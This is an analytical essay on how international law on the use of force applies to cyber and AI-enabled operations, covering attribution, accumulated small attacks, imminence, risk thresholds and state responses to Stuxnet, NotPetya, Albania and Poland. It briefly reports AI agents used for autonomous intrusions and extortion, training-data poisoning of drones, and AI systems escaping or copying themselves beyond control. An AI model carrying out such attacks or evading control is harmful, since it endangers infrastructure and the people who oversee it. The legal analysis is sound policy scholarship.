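A state whose drone attacks a clinic may say that an enemy tricked the drone, for example by putting stickers on the clinic to make it look like a military building or by poisoning the drone's training data. Buchan again relies on foreseeability. If a reasonable state would have known that the system was vulnerable, the interference does not break the chain of causation. A previous crash after jamming would be good evidence of this. If the state tested the system thoroughly, in line with prevailing industry standards, and the system had resisted similar attacks before, the interference is a new and independent cause and the state is not responsible.

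Marques would accept this excuse less often, because security researchers have documented data poisoning and similar techniques so well that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation should break the chain of causation. This rule is safer because "prevailing industry standards" may be poor, and a state could then call an attack unforeseeable because nobody in the industry had tested for it.

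A state can also be responsible for harm that results from someone else's innocent mistake. Buchan imagines a version of Stuxnet, the malware that targeted industrial control systems in Iran's nuclear programme and spread further than planned. In this version, a state hides an AI tool in a nuclear plant's isolated network, and a technician accidentally releases it onto the internet. Buchan would hold the state responsible for the harm abroad even if it took reasonable steps to confine the tool, because it is common knowledge that such programs can escape.

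The state that interferes with a drone can also be responsible. If it tricks the drone into attacking the wrong target, it should expect the attack. If it jams the drone's signals and reasonably expects only to cut off the operator, it is not responsible for an unexpected crash. Two states may therefore be responsible for the same strike, although the victim cannot recover more than it lost.

### States and private developers

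Private companies build most frontier AI, and lawyers dispute whether the customary ban on force binds anyone other than states.

A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that this holds whether a person or an AI system carried out the act. A private group's conduct is attributable to the state only if the state directs or controls it. Under the Nicaragua judgment, financing, organising and equipping the group is not enough, even if the state also helps to select its targets and plan its operations.

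In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its Claude Code tool to break into companies and government agencies with little human supervision. This was espionage, but if a similar operation had killed people, China would be responsible for it under Article 2(4) only if the group was an organ of the Chinese state or acted under that state's direction or control. The operation would not be an American use of force just because Anthropic built the tool.

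States cannot avoid their own duties by buying AI from a company. A panel described in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) noted that private companies have no obligation to ensure that armed forces follow the laws of war, and that states cannot outsource that obligation to them.

If a company's system escapes and does the same damage without a state directing it, the victims mostly have to rely on national law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which found that English private law can generally handle unintended harm from AI. The taskforce left open who is liable when an agent carries out a multi-step task autonomously, and how to attribute damage to which several AI systems contributed. Causation therefore remains a problem under national law, as it is under the Charter.

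An AI treaty could require each government to impose the red line on developers in its territory. The government would then be in breach if it failed to pass the necessary law or inspect those developers, and nobody would have to trace a death in one country to a model trained in another.

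## Adding up small harms and acting before harm occurs

A threshold of harm works badly when the harm comes in many small pieces that each fall below it. It also works badly when the harm comes all at once and is irreversible. States faced both problems in border conflicts long before they did in computer networks, and they still disagree about how to solve them.

### When small attacks add up

Under the accumulation of events doctrine, also called the "needle prick" doctrine, a state may treat a series of small attacks as one attack. Suppose a militia fires a few rockets across a border every week for a year, and no single volley is grave enough to be an armed attack. If each volley were judged separately, the victim state would never gain a right of self-defence, however many people died in total.

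The International Court of Justice has considered in at least three judgments whether a series of incidents can together amount to an armed attack, but it has never found that one did. In the Nicaragua case, the court knew too little about Nicaragua's raids into Honduras and Costa Rica to decide whether they were an armed attack "singly or collectively". In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the United States defended its destruction of Iranian oil platforms by citing a series of missile, mine and gunboat attacks in the Persian Gulf. The court held that these were not grave enough even when taken together. In the Armed Activities case of 2005, Uganda defended its military operations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by citing repeated rebel raids from Congolese territory. The court held that, even if the raids could be added up, the Congolese state was not responsible for them.

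The judges would have had no reason to write "collectively" if they had thought that incidents could never be combined. Yoram Dinstein, a leading authority on self-defence cited in the legal journal JUSTICE, also reads several of the court's judgments as leaving room for the doctrine. But this is weak support for a rule that could allow a state to go to war.

Governments have relied on the doctrine mostly in conflicts with armed groups. In the Lieber Institute's *Low-Intensity Cyber Operations and Regulation of the Resort to Force* (2024), Angela Morello cites the pre-1986 examples of Portugal and Israel, which both claimed to have long tolerated minor attacks. In autumn 2023 the United States bombed sites in eastern Syria used by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and allied militias, after attacks on American personnel that the Defense Department described as unsuccessful. In its letters to the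 Security Council, the United States emphasised how often the attacks had happened and said little about the damage. It did not strictly need this argument, since it regards any illegal use of force as enough to justify self-defence. Morello adds that states have also used the doctrine to excuse retaliation and disproportionate responses.

The Tallinn experts agreed that a victim may add smaller cyber incidents together if it has convincing evidence that they are related and that the same attacker, or attackers acting in concert, carried them out. The combined harm must reach the threshold for an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam found that every state that had addressed the question agreed, although they quote only France, Singapore and a NATO communiqué. France and Singapore both require a common attacker or coordination. NATO's leaders did not mention this requirement when they accepted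 in 2021, and again in 2023, that "cumulative" cyber activities might amount to an armed attack.

As Morello points out, the doctrine works differently in cyberspace. In a border conflict, it combines acts that are already uses of force into an armed attack, whereas many of the cyber operations that states want to combine might not count as force. Adding them up makes sense if each one falls short of force only because it does too little harm. A thousand one-hour power cuts could do as much harm as a single six-week cut, but a thousand thefts of secret files are still only espionage.

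Adding different kinds of harm is harder still. The Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* examines whether NATO's governing council could apply the doctrine to hybrid attacks, which have digital, physical and cognitive effects. The council would need some way to weigh a severed cable against a disinformation campaign, and the scale-and-effects test does not provide one. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by setting separate limits for harm to people and damage to property, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both.

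### Ransomware as a campaign

Lubin and O. Y. (2026), in *The Accumulation of Events Doctrine in Contemporary Challenges*, apply the doctrine to AI-enabled ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They argue that international law must adapt to ensure accountability for the cumulative injury a whole campaign inflicts.

One possible legal basis for adding up small harms is the rule on "composite acts" in Article 15 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Under this rule, a series of acts becomes a breach when the latest act, taken together with the earlier ones, is enough to constitute the wrong. The breach then extends back to the first act. Article 15 concerns whether a state has broken the law, not whether its victim may use force, so a mistake in applying it is less likely to start a war.

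The commission's commentary limits Article 15 to obligations that concern a series of acts as a whole, such as the bans on genocide and apartheid. The ban on force is not obviously one of these, since a single missile strike can breach it. Article 15 as it stands may not cover ransomware campaigns, which supports Lubin and O. Y.'s view that the law must adapt. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this problem by prohibiting the campaign itself.

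Adding up attacks also does not make a state responsible for them. CCDCOE's *Scenario 14* describes a hypothetical criminal group in one country whose ransomware disables town governments and health services in another. The first question is whether any state is responsible for the campaign. If none is, 400 attacks are no more a use of force by a state than one would be. Uganda's argument was flawed for the same reason.

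Opinio Juris' *Deterring the Next Invasion* (2023) argues more broadly for adding up a single aggressor's cyber operations. It claims that the weak international response to earlier Russian operations led to NotPetya, the 2017 malware that caused more than $10 billion in damage, and led the Kremlin to believe that the world would respond just as weakly to a full invasion of Ukraine. That account of the Kremlin's thinking is speculative. The article's comparison with criminal law is more useful, because criminal lawyers have long had to decide when several small offences count as one larger offence. In California, for example, prosecutors can add up related thefts to reach the $950 threshold for grand theft if the thief acted on "one intention, one general impulse, and one plan".

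### Four hundred attacks of $5 million

SB 53 allows less adding up of separate harms than California's theft law does. Suppose a gang gives an AI agent a list of 400 companies. Over three months, without human oversight, the agent breaks into each company and destroys $5 million worth of its property. The total is $2 billion, twice the amount in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, but that definition covers only harm from a "single incident". Each attack causes half of one per cent of the required damage.

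Real campaigns have been much smaller. According to Public Citizen's *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait*, a hacker used Anthropic's Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 from each. If all 17 had paid the highest demand, the total would have been $8.5 million. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig disclosed a more autonomous attack, in which an AI agent stole passwords and moved through the victim's network. ZeroFox, another security company, thought such agents were still likely to produce extortion demands that did not work, though criminals can presumably fix this flaw.

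A prosecutor might argue that the 400 attacks are a single incident, since the gang gave only one instruction. NotPetya also hit many companies, and most people would call it one incident because its makers released it once. It seems arbitrary to treat a worm that spreads by itself differently from an agent that works through a list. But SB 53 does not define "single incident", and legislators removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft. A court could reasonably infer that they did not want separate attacks added together.

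The table compares four possible wordings of a $1 billion threshold. In the second case, 2,000 criminals who have never met use the same model once each, and each does $600,000 of damage, for a total of $1.2 billion. In the third, one gang carries out 40 attacks a year for ten years, each doing $5 million of damage, and changes models every year.

| Harm that counts towards $1 billion | 400 attacks in three months | 2,000 unrelated criminals | 400 attacks in ten years |
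| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From a single incident | Probably below | Below | Below |
| From a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Above | Below | Probably above |
| From all uses of one model within 12 months | Above | Above | Below |
| From related incidents within 12 months, by one actor or several acting together | Above | Below | Below |

The July wording would cover the campaign, but without a time limit it could also cover a decade of ordinary crime. Counting all uses of one model is worse for a prohibition, because the total depends heavily on how popular the model is. A model with 100 million users would do as much total damage as a rival with one million users who were each a hundred times more likely to cause harm. That total might still be a sensible basis for a duty to plan, since a developer can reduce it with better safeguards.

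The last wording, which adapts the Tallinn conditions, gives the best results of the four, but it would be hard to enforce because somebody has to prove that the incidents are related. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Cyber Operations and the Threshold for Cyber Warfare*, give the example of a scan of a server in Ohio, phishing emails to a contractor in Texas and an outage in New York. These could all belong to one campaign, but the victims would not know unless a central agency compared their records. If the gang's agent ran on a company's hosted model, the company might find all 400 attacks in its own logs, but it would have no such logs if the gang had downloaded the model and run it on its own computers.

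### Imminent attacks

Adding up incidents does not help when the first one is catastrophic. Read literally, Article 51 of the UN Charter would require a state to wait until it is attacked before defending itself. Most states that have addressed the issue accept self-defense against an imminent attack, and Rule 73 of the Tallinn Manual extends this to cyber operations.

The traditional test for imminence comes from letters that Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote after British forces crossed into American territory to attack Canadian rebels. He thought the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Most of the Tallinn experts considered this unworkable for cyber operations, because a victim can rarely predict when an attack will come and may suffer its effects almost at once.

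They preferred the "last possible window of opportunity" test, which scholars developed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allows a state to act when an attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim will lose its chance to defend itself effectively if it waits. Australia defends this approach by pointing out that an attacker could launch a lethal cyber operation in a split second. France is stricter and requires the attack to be imminent and certain. The African Union's members call the question "controversial" and favour a narrow reading of the exceptions to the ban on force.

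A last-window test would suit some AI risks. Once somebody has posted a dangerous model's weights online, or a system has copied itself to computers that nobody can trace, its developer may never regain control. But the test also requires an attacker who is committed to attacking, which would exclude accidents, because a developer whose system escapes may not have meant any harm. If drafters dropped that requirement, they would need another limit, because any powerful system might turn out to be the last one that people could stop, and a government could use the test to justify acting against any developer it disliked.

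### Threats and planted software

Anticipatory self-defence lets the victim respond before an attack occurs, but it does not mean that the other state has already used force. Article 2(4) partly covers this earlier period by also banning threats of force. Under Rule 70 of the Tallinn Manual, a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be an unlawful use of force. A government can therefore breach the rule with a speech, even if no harm occurs.

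A threat must be communicated, however, so a state that hides malware in a rival's power grid without telling anyone has not made one. On the usual view it has not used force either, because nothing has stopped working, although it may have violated the rival's sovereignty.

The best-known recent case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and several allies have linked to the Chinese state. In 2024 American agencies warned that the group had gained access to energy, water and communications networks so that it could disrupt them in a future crisis. The Cyber Escalation Atlas, a website that catalogues cyber operations, lists the case as espionage but raises the question of whether such access is a threat of force. It is hard to call the access a threat while it is secret, but easier if the intruder lets the victim find it and then makes demands.

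The Tallinn experts compared a logic bomb, which goes off automatically under set conditions, to a naval mine in a shipping lane. The attack is imminent if those conditions are likely to occur. They treated malware that waits for a command differently, because it only gives its owner the ability to attack later. That attack is not imminent until the owner has decided to use the malware and the victim is about to lose its last chance to act.

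An AI agent ordered to shut down a power grid if war breaks out would resemble the logic bomb. An agent that can choose when to act fits neither description, because no set condition triggers it and no human has to decide to attack first. An investigator would have to predict the agent's behaviour from its instructions and its record in testing.

France is willing to intervene earlier than the usual view allows. Its 2019 position, which Schmitt quotes for the Lieber Institute, suggests that breaking into military systems to compromise French defences could itself be a use of force. Under that approach, the relevant consequence may be the loss of security, even if no equipment has failed yet.

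### The case for an earlier trigger

Wilson and Donnelly call the effects-based approach "dangerously reactive". One of their examples is Triton, malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers had designed it to disable the system that shuts the plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. A coding error made the safety controllers shut the plant down instead, and nobody died. If the malware had worked, an explosion could have released toxic gas and killed workers and nearby residents. A test based only on actual effects would treat the operation as a temporary shutdown, and its makers would be judged more leniently because of their own mistake.

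One proposal is to judge an operation by its target, so that any attack on a hospital or nuclear plant, for instance, would cross the threshold whether or not it succeeded. Hines proposes a narrower change, which would allow self-defence when a state has clear and convincing evidence that a hostile act has fundamentally compromised crucial infrastructure or is "imminently poised" to do so. Hines argues that this would deter aggressors without leading to widespread escalation.

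Wilson and Donnelly themselves provide some of the best evidence against an earlier trigger. They warn that a victim may retaliate against an innocent country if the attacker routed its operation through that country's computers. The malware that disrupted the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics contained code that looked North Korean, but investigators eventually traced it to Russian military intelligence. Wilson and Donnelly estimate that identifying an attacker confidently enough to justify a military strike could take months or years. A state that acts before the damage is done will usually have less evidence, and it may be unable to tell whether an intruder is copying a power company's files or preparing to cut off the power.

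Waiting has risks too, especially after repeated attacks. Tom Ruys, a scholar of self-defence whom JUSTICE quotes, would not automatically rule out self-defence if a state has suffered a series of armed attacks and more are likely to follow imminently. Otherwise, an enemy could strike, stop, and claim each time that the attack was over. This is a more cautious basis for acting early than the discovery of a suspicious file in a power station, because the earlier attacks are evidence about the next one.

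An AI red line can have an earlier trigger if the response to crossing it is milder. If inspectors wrongly make a company suspend a model for a month, the company loses money and customers but can start again, whereas a missile strike on the wrong country can't be undone. An early trigger therefore makes sense for inspections and temporary suspensions, but much less sense for military action against a data centre. Even temporary suspensions need some protection against abuse, since governments could use false alarms to delay a rival's AI industry.

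### Forecasts in place of effects

Drafters could keep harm in the definition of a breach and still allow early action by prohibiting an unacceptable *risk* of harm. SB 53 uses risk to decide what developers must plan for. A prohibition would depend much more heavily on the risk estimate, because a small change in it could make a system illegal.

Suppose a treaty bans any AI system that has more than a one-in-500 chance per year of causing a power cut that kills over 50 people. For one system, an assessor makes four estimates:

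- a 50% chance that somebody uses it to attack a power grid that year;
- a 20% chance that it then gets into the grid's network;
- a 10% chance that, once inside, it reaches the controls;
- a 10% chance that the resulting power cut kills more than 50 people.

Multiplying these gives 0.1%, or one in 1,000, so the system is legal. But if each of the last three estimates is too low by a factor of three, the real risk is 27 times higher, or about one in 37. The system would then be far over the limit, although no single error was very large.

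Testers can measure some of these chances more easily than others. They can run the system against a copy of a network and count how often it gets in, much as the UK AI Security Institute does with simulated company networks, but no similar experiment can show how many criminals will try or how well hospitals will cope without electricity. The measurable part of the forecast is therefore mostly about what the system can do. As a result, a rule about the risk of harm brings back, as evidence, the technical features that an effects-based threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

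Courts can judge whether harm was reasonably foreseeable more easily than an assessor can judge future risk, because courts already know what happened. The assessor must first decide which possible disasters to consider.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and reports no consensus on the best methods for modelling AI risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it, so two developers could follow the code and produce estimates that nobody can compare.

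Nuclear engineers have used numerical risk models since at least 1975, when the US Reactor Safety Study broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. Such models work best when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a machine might fail. Jackson and colleagues explain that general-purpose AI does not meet this condition, because people use it for so many tasks in so many settings. Its errors can also be hard to spot, and its reasoning is opaque. Cybersecurity methods have a different weakness, because their designers planned for human attackers, not for AI systems whose abilities change quickly.

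Research on catastrophic AI risks has produced increasingly detailed scenarios, but Jackson and colleagues found few methods for assigning probabilities to them. One proposal is to use Bayesian networks, which represent how the chance of one event depends on others. In the power-grid example, a system skilled enough to get into the network may also be unusually good at reaching the controls. If the chance of that step is really 50% instead of 10%, the overall risk rises fivefold, to one in 200, and the system becomes illegal. A Bayesian network can represent this connection and incorporate new test results. But it needs starting estimates, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated ones.

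Jackson and colleagues also review a separate approach, which guides assessors through possible hazards and places each risk in a broad band. This expresses the uncertainty more honestly, but a treaty with a limit of one in 500 could not use a band running from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

These forecasts are too unreliable to use in deciding whether a particular developer has broken an international prohibition. They are more useful earlier, when negotiators are deciding which capabilities to restrict and how much margin for error to leave. In the power-grid example, negotiators could conclude that any system that breaks into more than 10% of a set of test networks is too dangerous to release. An inspector could check whether a system exceeds that limit without estimating how many criminals will attack a grid next year, and the negotiators could change the limit if better evidence showed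 it was too high or too low.

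## Who decides, and how states have judged real cyber operations

No inspector checks whether a cyber operation meets the scale-and-effects test. When an operation does serious harm, the victim's government is the first to decide whether it was a use of force, and it usually doesn't make that decision public. Governments have published dozens of papers on how they would apply the law to cyber operations, but they have almost never publicly applied it to a real one.

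### Judges in their own case

Schmitt and Pakkam explain that only states can interpret the existing rules with authority. Until states agree on a reading, each has a "margin of appreciation", meaning some freedom to apply the rules as it understands them, provided it acts in good faith. This freedom is most dangerous in self-defence, because a government that believes it is under attack may launch missiles before anyone else has looked at its evidence.

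Article 51 requires that government to report to the Security Council, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023) summarises a 2022 discussion of this problem among officials and academics. A permanent member that is a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes to recommend a peaceful settlement, but it can use its veto if the dispute gets worse and the Council considers sanctions or military action. Staying silent during the talks and then vetoing those measures would, however, damage its reputation.

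The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it is slow. Its judgment on the Iranian oil platforms came sixteen years after the first American strike on them. No international court appears to have applied the scale-and-effects test to a cyber operation.

### Four operations and what governments called them

Security researchers found the Stuxnet malware in June 2010. It had infected the control systems at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, and changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the malware, but neither government has officially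 admitted this. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged in November 2010 that enemy software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. His government did not publicly claim a right of self-defence.

The Tallinn experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it damaged equipment. Only some of them thought it was also an armed attack, and they added that the attackers might have been able to claim self-defence if they were trying to prevent an imminent attack by Iran. In 2020, ten years after the centrifuges broke, Iran's armed forces published a position that would probably class Stuxnet as a use of force. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, the position treats widespread and grave material damage as force and extends the prohibition to "vital national infrastructures".

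NotPetya did far more economic damage. In June 2017 its makers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, from which it spread around the world and made computers unusable. The shipping company Maersk alone put its losses at up to $300 million. In February 2018 the United States, the United Kingdom and several allies blamed the Russian military. The White House called the operation "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised consequences. The United States then imposed sanctions and, in 2020, brought criminal charges against six Russian intelligence officers. The British government accused Russia of disregarding Ukraine's sovereignty. That accusation is hard to reconcile with the British view that sovereignty is only a principle, which the attorney general set out three months later. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom publicly called NotPetya a use of force.

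Judges in New Jersey did have to classify NotPetya in an insurance dispute. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for its losses, and its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". An appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action. The court was interpreting an insurance contract, so its ruling does not settle anything under the UN Charter.

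Albania came closer to using the Charter's language. In July 2022 attackers encrypted and wiped Albanian government computers, and the government, which had recently moved most of its services online, had to shut its websites. American investigators found that the attackers had entered the network about 14 months earlier. Microsoft's investigators judged that the wiping had affected less than 10% of the systems. In September Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran for the "aggression", broke off diplomatic relations and gave embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Iran denied responsibility. NATO's governing council condemned the operation without calling it an armed attack.

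Rama later told Politico that his government had considered invoking Article 5, NATO's collective-defence clause. He decided against it, saying he respected his allies too much to tell them what to do. He had also called the damage minimal compared with what the attackers wanted. Any state may expel diplomats without proving that anyone broke the law, so Albania could respond forcefully and leave the legal question open.

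The most recent case is an attack on Poland's energy system on 29 December 2025. According to CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They damaged control equipment at the farms, which lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software stopped a program designed to wipe data. CERT Polska compared the attacks to arson.

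Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed groups linked to Russian intelligence, but investigators disagreed about which ones. CERT Polska pointed to a group that other governments associate with Russia's domestic security service, while the security company ESET suspected one in military intelligence. Tusk does not seem to have called the operation a use of force. Poland's 2022 position, which Schmitt and Pakkam quote, gives "permanent and significant damage" to a power plant as an example of force, so Poland would have found it much harder to avoid saying whether a successful attack on the heating plant was a use of force.

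The table compares each operation with a physical one, as the scale-and-effects test requires. The comparisons and the answers in the third column are inferences.

| Operation | Closest physical comparison | Would that be force? | How officials described the operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet | Foreign saboteurs smash 1,000 centrifuges | Yes | Software problems caused by enemies |
| NotPetya | Foreign agents destroy office computers in dozens of countries | Probably | A reckless attack that disregarded Ukraine's sovereignty |
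| Albania | Foreign agents close government offices and burn some of the files | Doubtful | Aggression by Iran |
| Poland | Foreign agents set fire to control boxes at wind farms | Probably, if the damage is more than trivial | Comparable to arson |

A smaller incident in Norway involved a dam, the standard example. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would not count as force under an effects-based threshold, but a threshold based on the target would put it in the same class as a flood that kills 40 people.

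No state appears to have formally called a cyber operation by itself an armed attack. Cyber operations often accompany conventional ones. Hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which also cut remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Ukraine could claim self-defence without classifying this operation because Russian troops were crossing its border.

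### Why governments avoid the label

The simplest explanation is that most operations do too little harm. That probably explains the cases of Albania and Poland, where the attackers achieved much less than they wanted. It doesn't explain Stuxnet, which broke machinery, and it is a weak explanation for NotPetya.

The need to keep evidence secret, another common explanation, better explains why governments do not say who attacked them than why they avoid a legal label. Participants in the Tallinn workshops noted that a victim may not want to disclose what it knows, and that it may stay silent while it finishes an investigation. But by the time the United States had charged six named Russian officers over NotPetya, it had already revealed a good deal of its evidence, and calling the operation a use of force would have revealed nothing more about its sources.

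Calling a cyber operation an armed attack can also create pressure to respond. The victim of an armed attack may answer with missiles or troops if doing so is necessary and proportionate. Poland has defended this right, arguing that an attacker may depend too little on computers for a cyber response to hurt it. A government that announces an armed attack is therefore claiming a right to go to war, and it may look weak if it then only expels some diplomats. Albania would have forced the same choice on its allies if it had invoked Article 5 over an operation that killed nobody. Article 5 lets each ally decide what action is necessary, but they would have had to decide in public.

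Governments also want to keep the freedom to run their own operations. If the United States had called NotPetya a use of force because of its economic damage, other states could have used the same argument against American operations. The risk is greater for the United States because it treats every illegal use of force as an armed attack, which gives the victim a right of self-defence. If Stuxnet was a use of force, as the Tallinn experts concluded, and the United States helped to build it, then on the American view Iran had that right, unless the operation was lawful. This motive is less convincing for Albania, which is not known for attacking other countries' networks.

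Finally, a government may want to keep its options open. In a September 2025 briefing to a Council of Europe committee, Agnes Kasper, whose survey of NATO allies appeared earlier, said the reasons states give for holding back include secrecy, deliberate omissions and a wish to keep policy flexible. She was discussing general legal positions, but the same motives probably apply to individual incidents. A government that has never classified a five-day banking outage can still choose whether to call the next one a use of force, depending on whether it wants to retaliate.

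Governments seem to have avoided saying whether Stuxnet and NotPetya were uses of force mainly because they wanted to avoid pressure to respond and to keep their freedom of action. Both reasons would remain even with better evidence and clearer legal tests, so a more precise definition of force would not by itself have led these governments to take a position.

Staying silent also carries risks for a state. Officials whom Kasper and her colleagues consulted worried that others might take a state's silence for agreement, though legal experts warned against assuming this. Some feared that non-state actors would fill the gaps left by silent states, or that richer countries would set the rules for everyone. A state that habitually ignores damage can also weaken its later complaints. If Poland never calls an attack on its wind farms unlawful force, Russia can point to that when a similar attack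 does more damage.

### Whether the threshold holds states back

Defenders of the scale-and-effects test can read the same record more optimistically. States have spent billions on offensive cyber forces, yet there is no publicly established case of one state using a cyber operation alone to kill large numbers of people in another. States steal files, disrupt services and keep hidden access to power grids, but they mostly stop short of harm that nearly everyone agrees is force. On this view, the threshold has succeeded, and states have not announced an armed attack because there has not been a clear one.

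A few decisions by American officials fit this view. According to the New York Times, they considered using a cyber operation to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but held back because the damage might spread through the world's financial system. In 2011 they discussed using one to disable Libya's air defences and decided against it, partly because they feared setting a precedent for Russia and China. In June 2019 President Donald Trump called off air strikes on Iran after hearing that they might kill 150 people, and the United States carried out a cyber operation instead.

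None of these decisions was clearly made because of Article 2(4). The officials in 2003 were worried about the banks. Those in 2011 were already planning to bomb Libya with the Security Council's authorisation, so they could hardly have been trying to avoid force. Trump may have chosen the cyber operation because it was less likely to start a war, and he could have made the same choice even if international law had no rule on the subject.

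Legal restraint and fear of retaliation are hard to tell apart because they would lead to almost the same behaviour, with governments running many operations that do a little harm and very few that kill people. Technical difficulty would produce a similar pattern, since making a power station explode takes more skill than deleting its files. Spies also usually prefer to leave a network running, because they can't collect intelligence from one that is down.

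Better evidence would be a record of a government that had an effective operation ready, expected no retaliation, and still cancelled it on legal advice, but governments keep such records secret. One official quoted in Kasper's briefing said that the prospect of legal consequences helps ensure restraint, but officials who work on legal positions have an incentive to believe that those positions matter.

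The threshold may also encourage attacks that fall below it, as the one on Poland's wind farms suggests. Even if few attacks cross the threshold, the victim of a lesser one can lose a billion dollars and get little help.

### What the United Nations has agreed

Russia put the security of information technology on the UN General Assembly's agenda in 1998. *Introduction* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) counts six groups of governmental experts since 2004, four of which agreed on a report, and two working groups open to all states. These groups decided by consensus, so a single member could block any sentence.

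The experts still made progress, and *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) traces it from one report to the next. In 2013 they first agreed that international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to what states do with computers. In 2015 they listed the most important principles, including the ban on force and the rule against intervention. They also noted four principles from the law of war (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction) without naming that body of law.

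The next group failed in 2017, partly because its members disagreed about how international law applies. Cuba's expert objected to treating cyber operations as grounds for self-defence, warning that this would impose the "Law of the Jungle" and favour powerful states over weak ones. His worry was reasonable, because a strong state can exploit a right to respond to malware with military force much more easily than a small state can, especially if it also decides for itself who sent the malware.

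The 2021 group found wording acceptable both to states that wanted to mention self-defence and to states that did not. Its report refers to states' "inherent right" to take measures consistent with international law and recognised in the Charter. Schmitt and Pakkam point out that the word "inherent" appears in the Charter only in Article 51, so the experts must have meant self-defence. That reading is persuasive, but the group left out the term "self-defence".

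In the same report, the experts named international humanitarian law for the first time and specified that it applies only in armed conflict. A parallel working group produced a less detailed report in 2021, but its consensus had more political weight because all UN members could take part.

The last working group met from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador. Delegations made 3,210 statements over eleven sessions, and the group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). According to *UN Norms*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the report added little, and the 2015 agreement remains the high point of the negotiations. Global Partners Digital (2025) described the talks on international law as "a fight to the finish" and thought that too much was given up to reach consensus.

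Besides its passages on law, the 2015 report contained eleven voluntary norms. One is that states should not harm the information systems of another state's computer emergency response teams. This is a conduct rule based on the target, so a state would breach it by attacking the team that defends Polish networks, however little damage the attack did. Governments agreed on this norm while they still could not say how much economic damage amounts to force. But the comparison is not entirely fair to the effects-based threshold, because states give up less by accepting a voluntary norm than by accepting a rule that could justify war.

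### Existing law or a new treaty

Delegations to the last working group also disagreed about whether existing law is enough. Gronke and Steinbrecher found that the EU, Australia, Japan and Israel were among those who thought it was and wanted to work out how it applies. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Pakistan were among those proposing new binding rules, perhaps in a treaty, to fill gaps they attributed to the technology's unusual features. Brazil, the Philippines and Egypt saw no contradiction between the two approaches, since discussing existing law might show where new rules are needed.

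A treaty could answer questions that the Charter leaves open, such as whether deleting bank records is force. However, states that cannot agree on how existing law applies may not agree on a treaty either. Negotiations could also give the impression that states are free to do as they like until a treaty exists. Brazil's middle position seems the most sensible, because a list of the cases that existing law cannot settle would give treaty negotiators something definite to work on.

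These arguments have moved to a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes* explains that it runs in five-year cycles, with annual plenaries in the first four years and a review in the fifth. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that at the first plenary, held in New York in July 2026, international law shared one of the five days with two other agenda items. The forum has two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on building the capacity to protect it, so neither is devoted to law.

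AI came up at that plenary mainly as a threat. Delegates said it speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities and makes attacks easier for people with fewer resources. Some delegations also, understandably, wanted to avoid repeating the work of other UN bodies on AI governance. But an AI agent that disables a hospital in another country would be a matter for both cybersecurity and AI governance, and each forum could leave it to the other.

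### National positions, exercises and the third Tallinn Manual

While the UN groups argued over single words, governments were publishing their own views. By October 2026, 37 states had done so, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). Kasper and two colleagues wrote CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities* (2025) for the remaining states, drawing on closed discussions with 77 officials from 46 states. They launched it during the last session of the UN working group.

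Nearly all of those officials and the project's experts thought that national positions carry some legal weight, but they disagreed about what kind. Many thought a position could help interpret a treaty such as the UN Charter. A position can also be evidence of what a state accepts as binding, which is one of the two elements of customary law. The other is conduct, and the experts disagreed about whether publishing a position counts as conduct too, since a government could then supply both elements with a single document.

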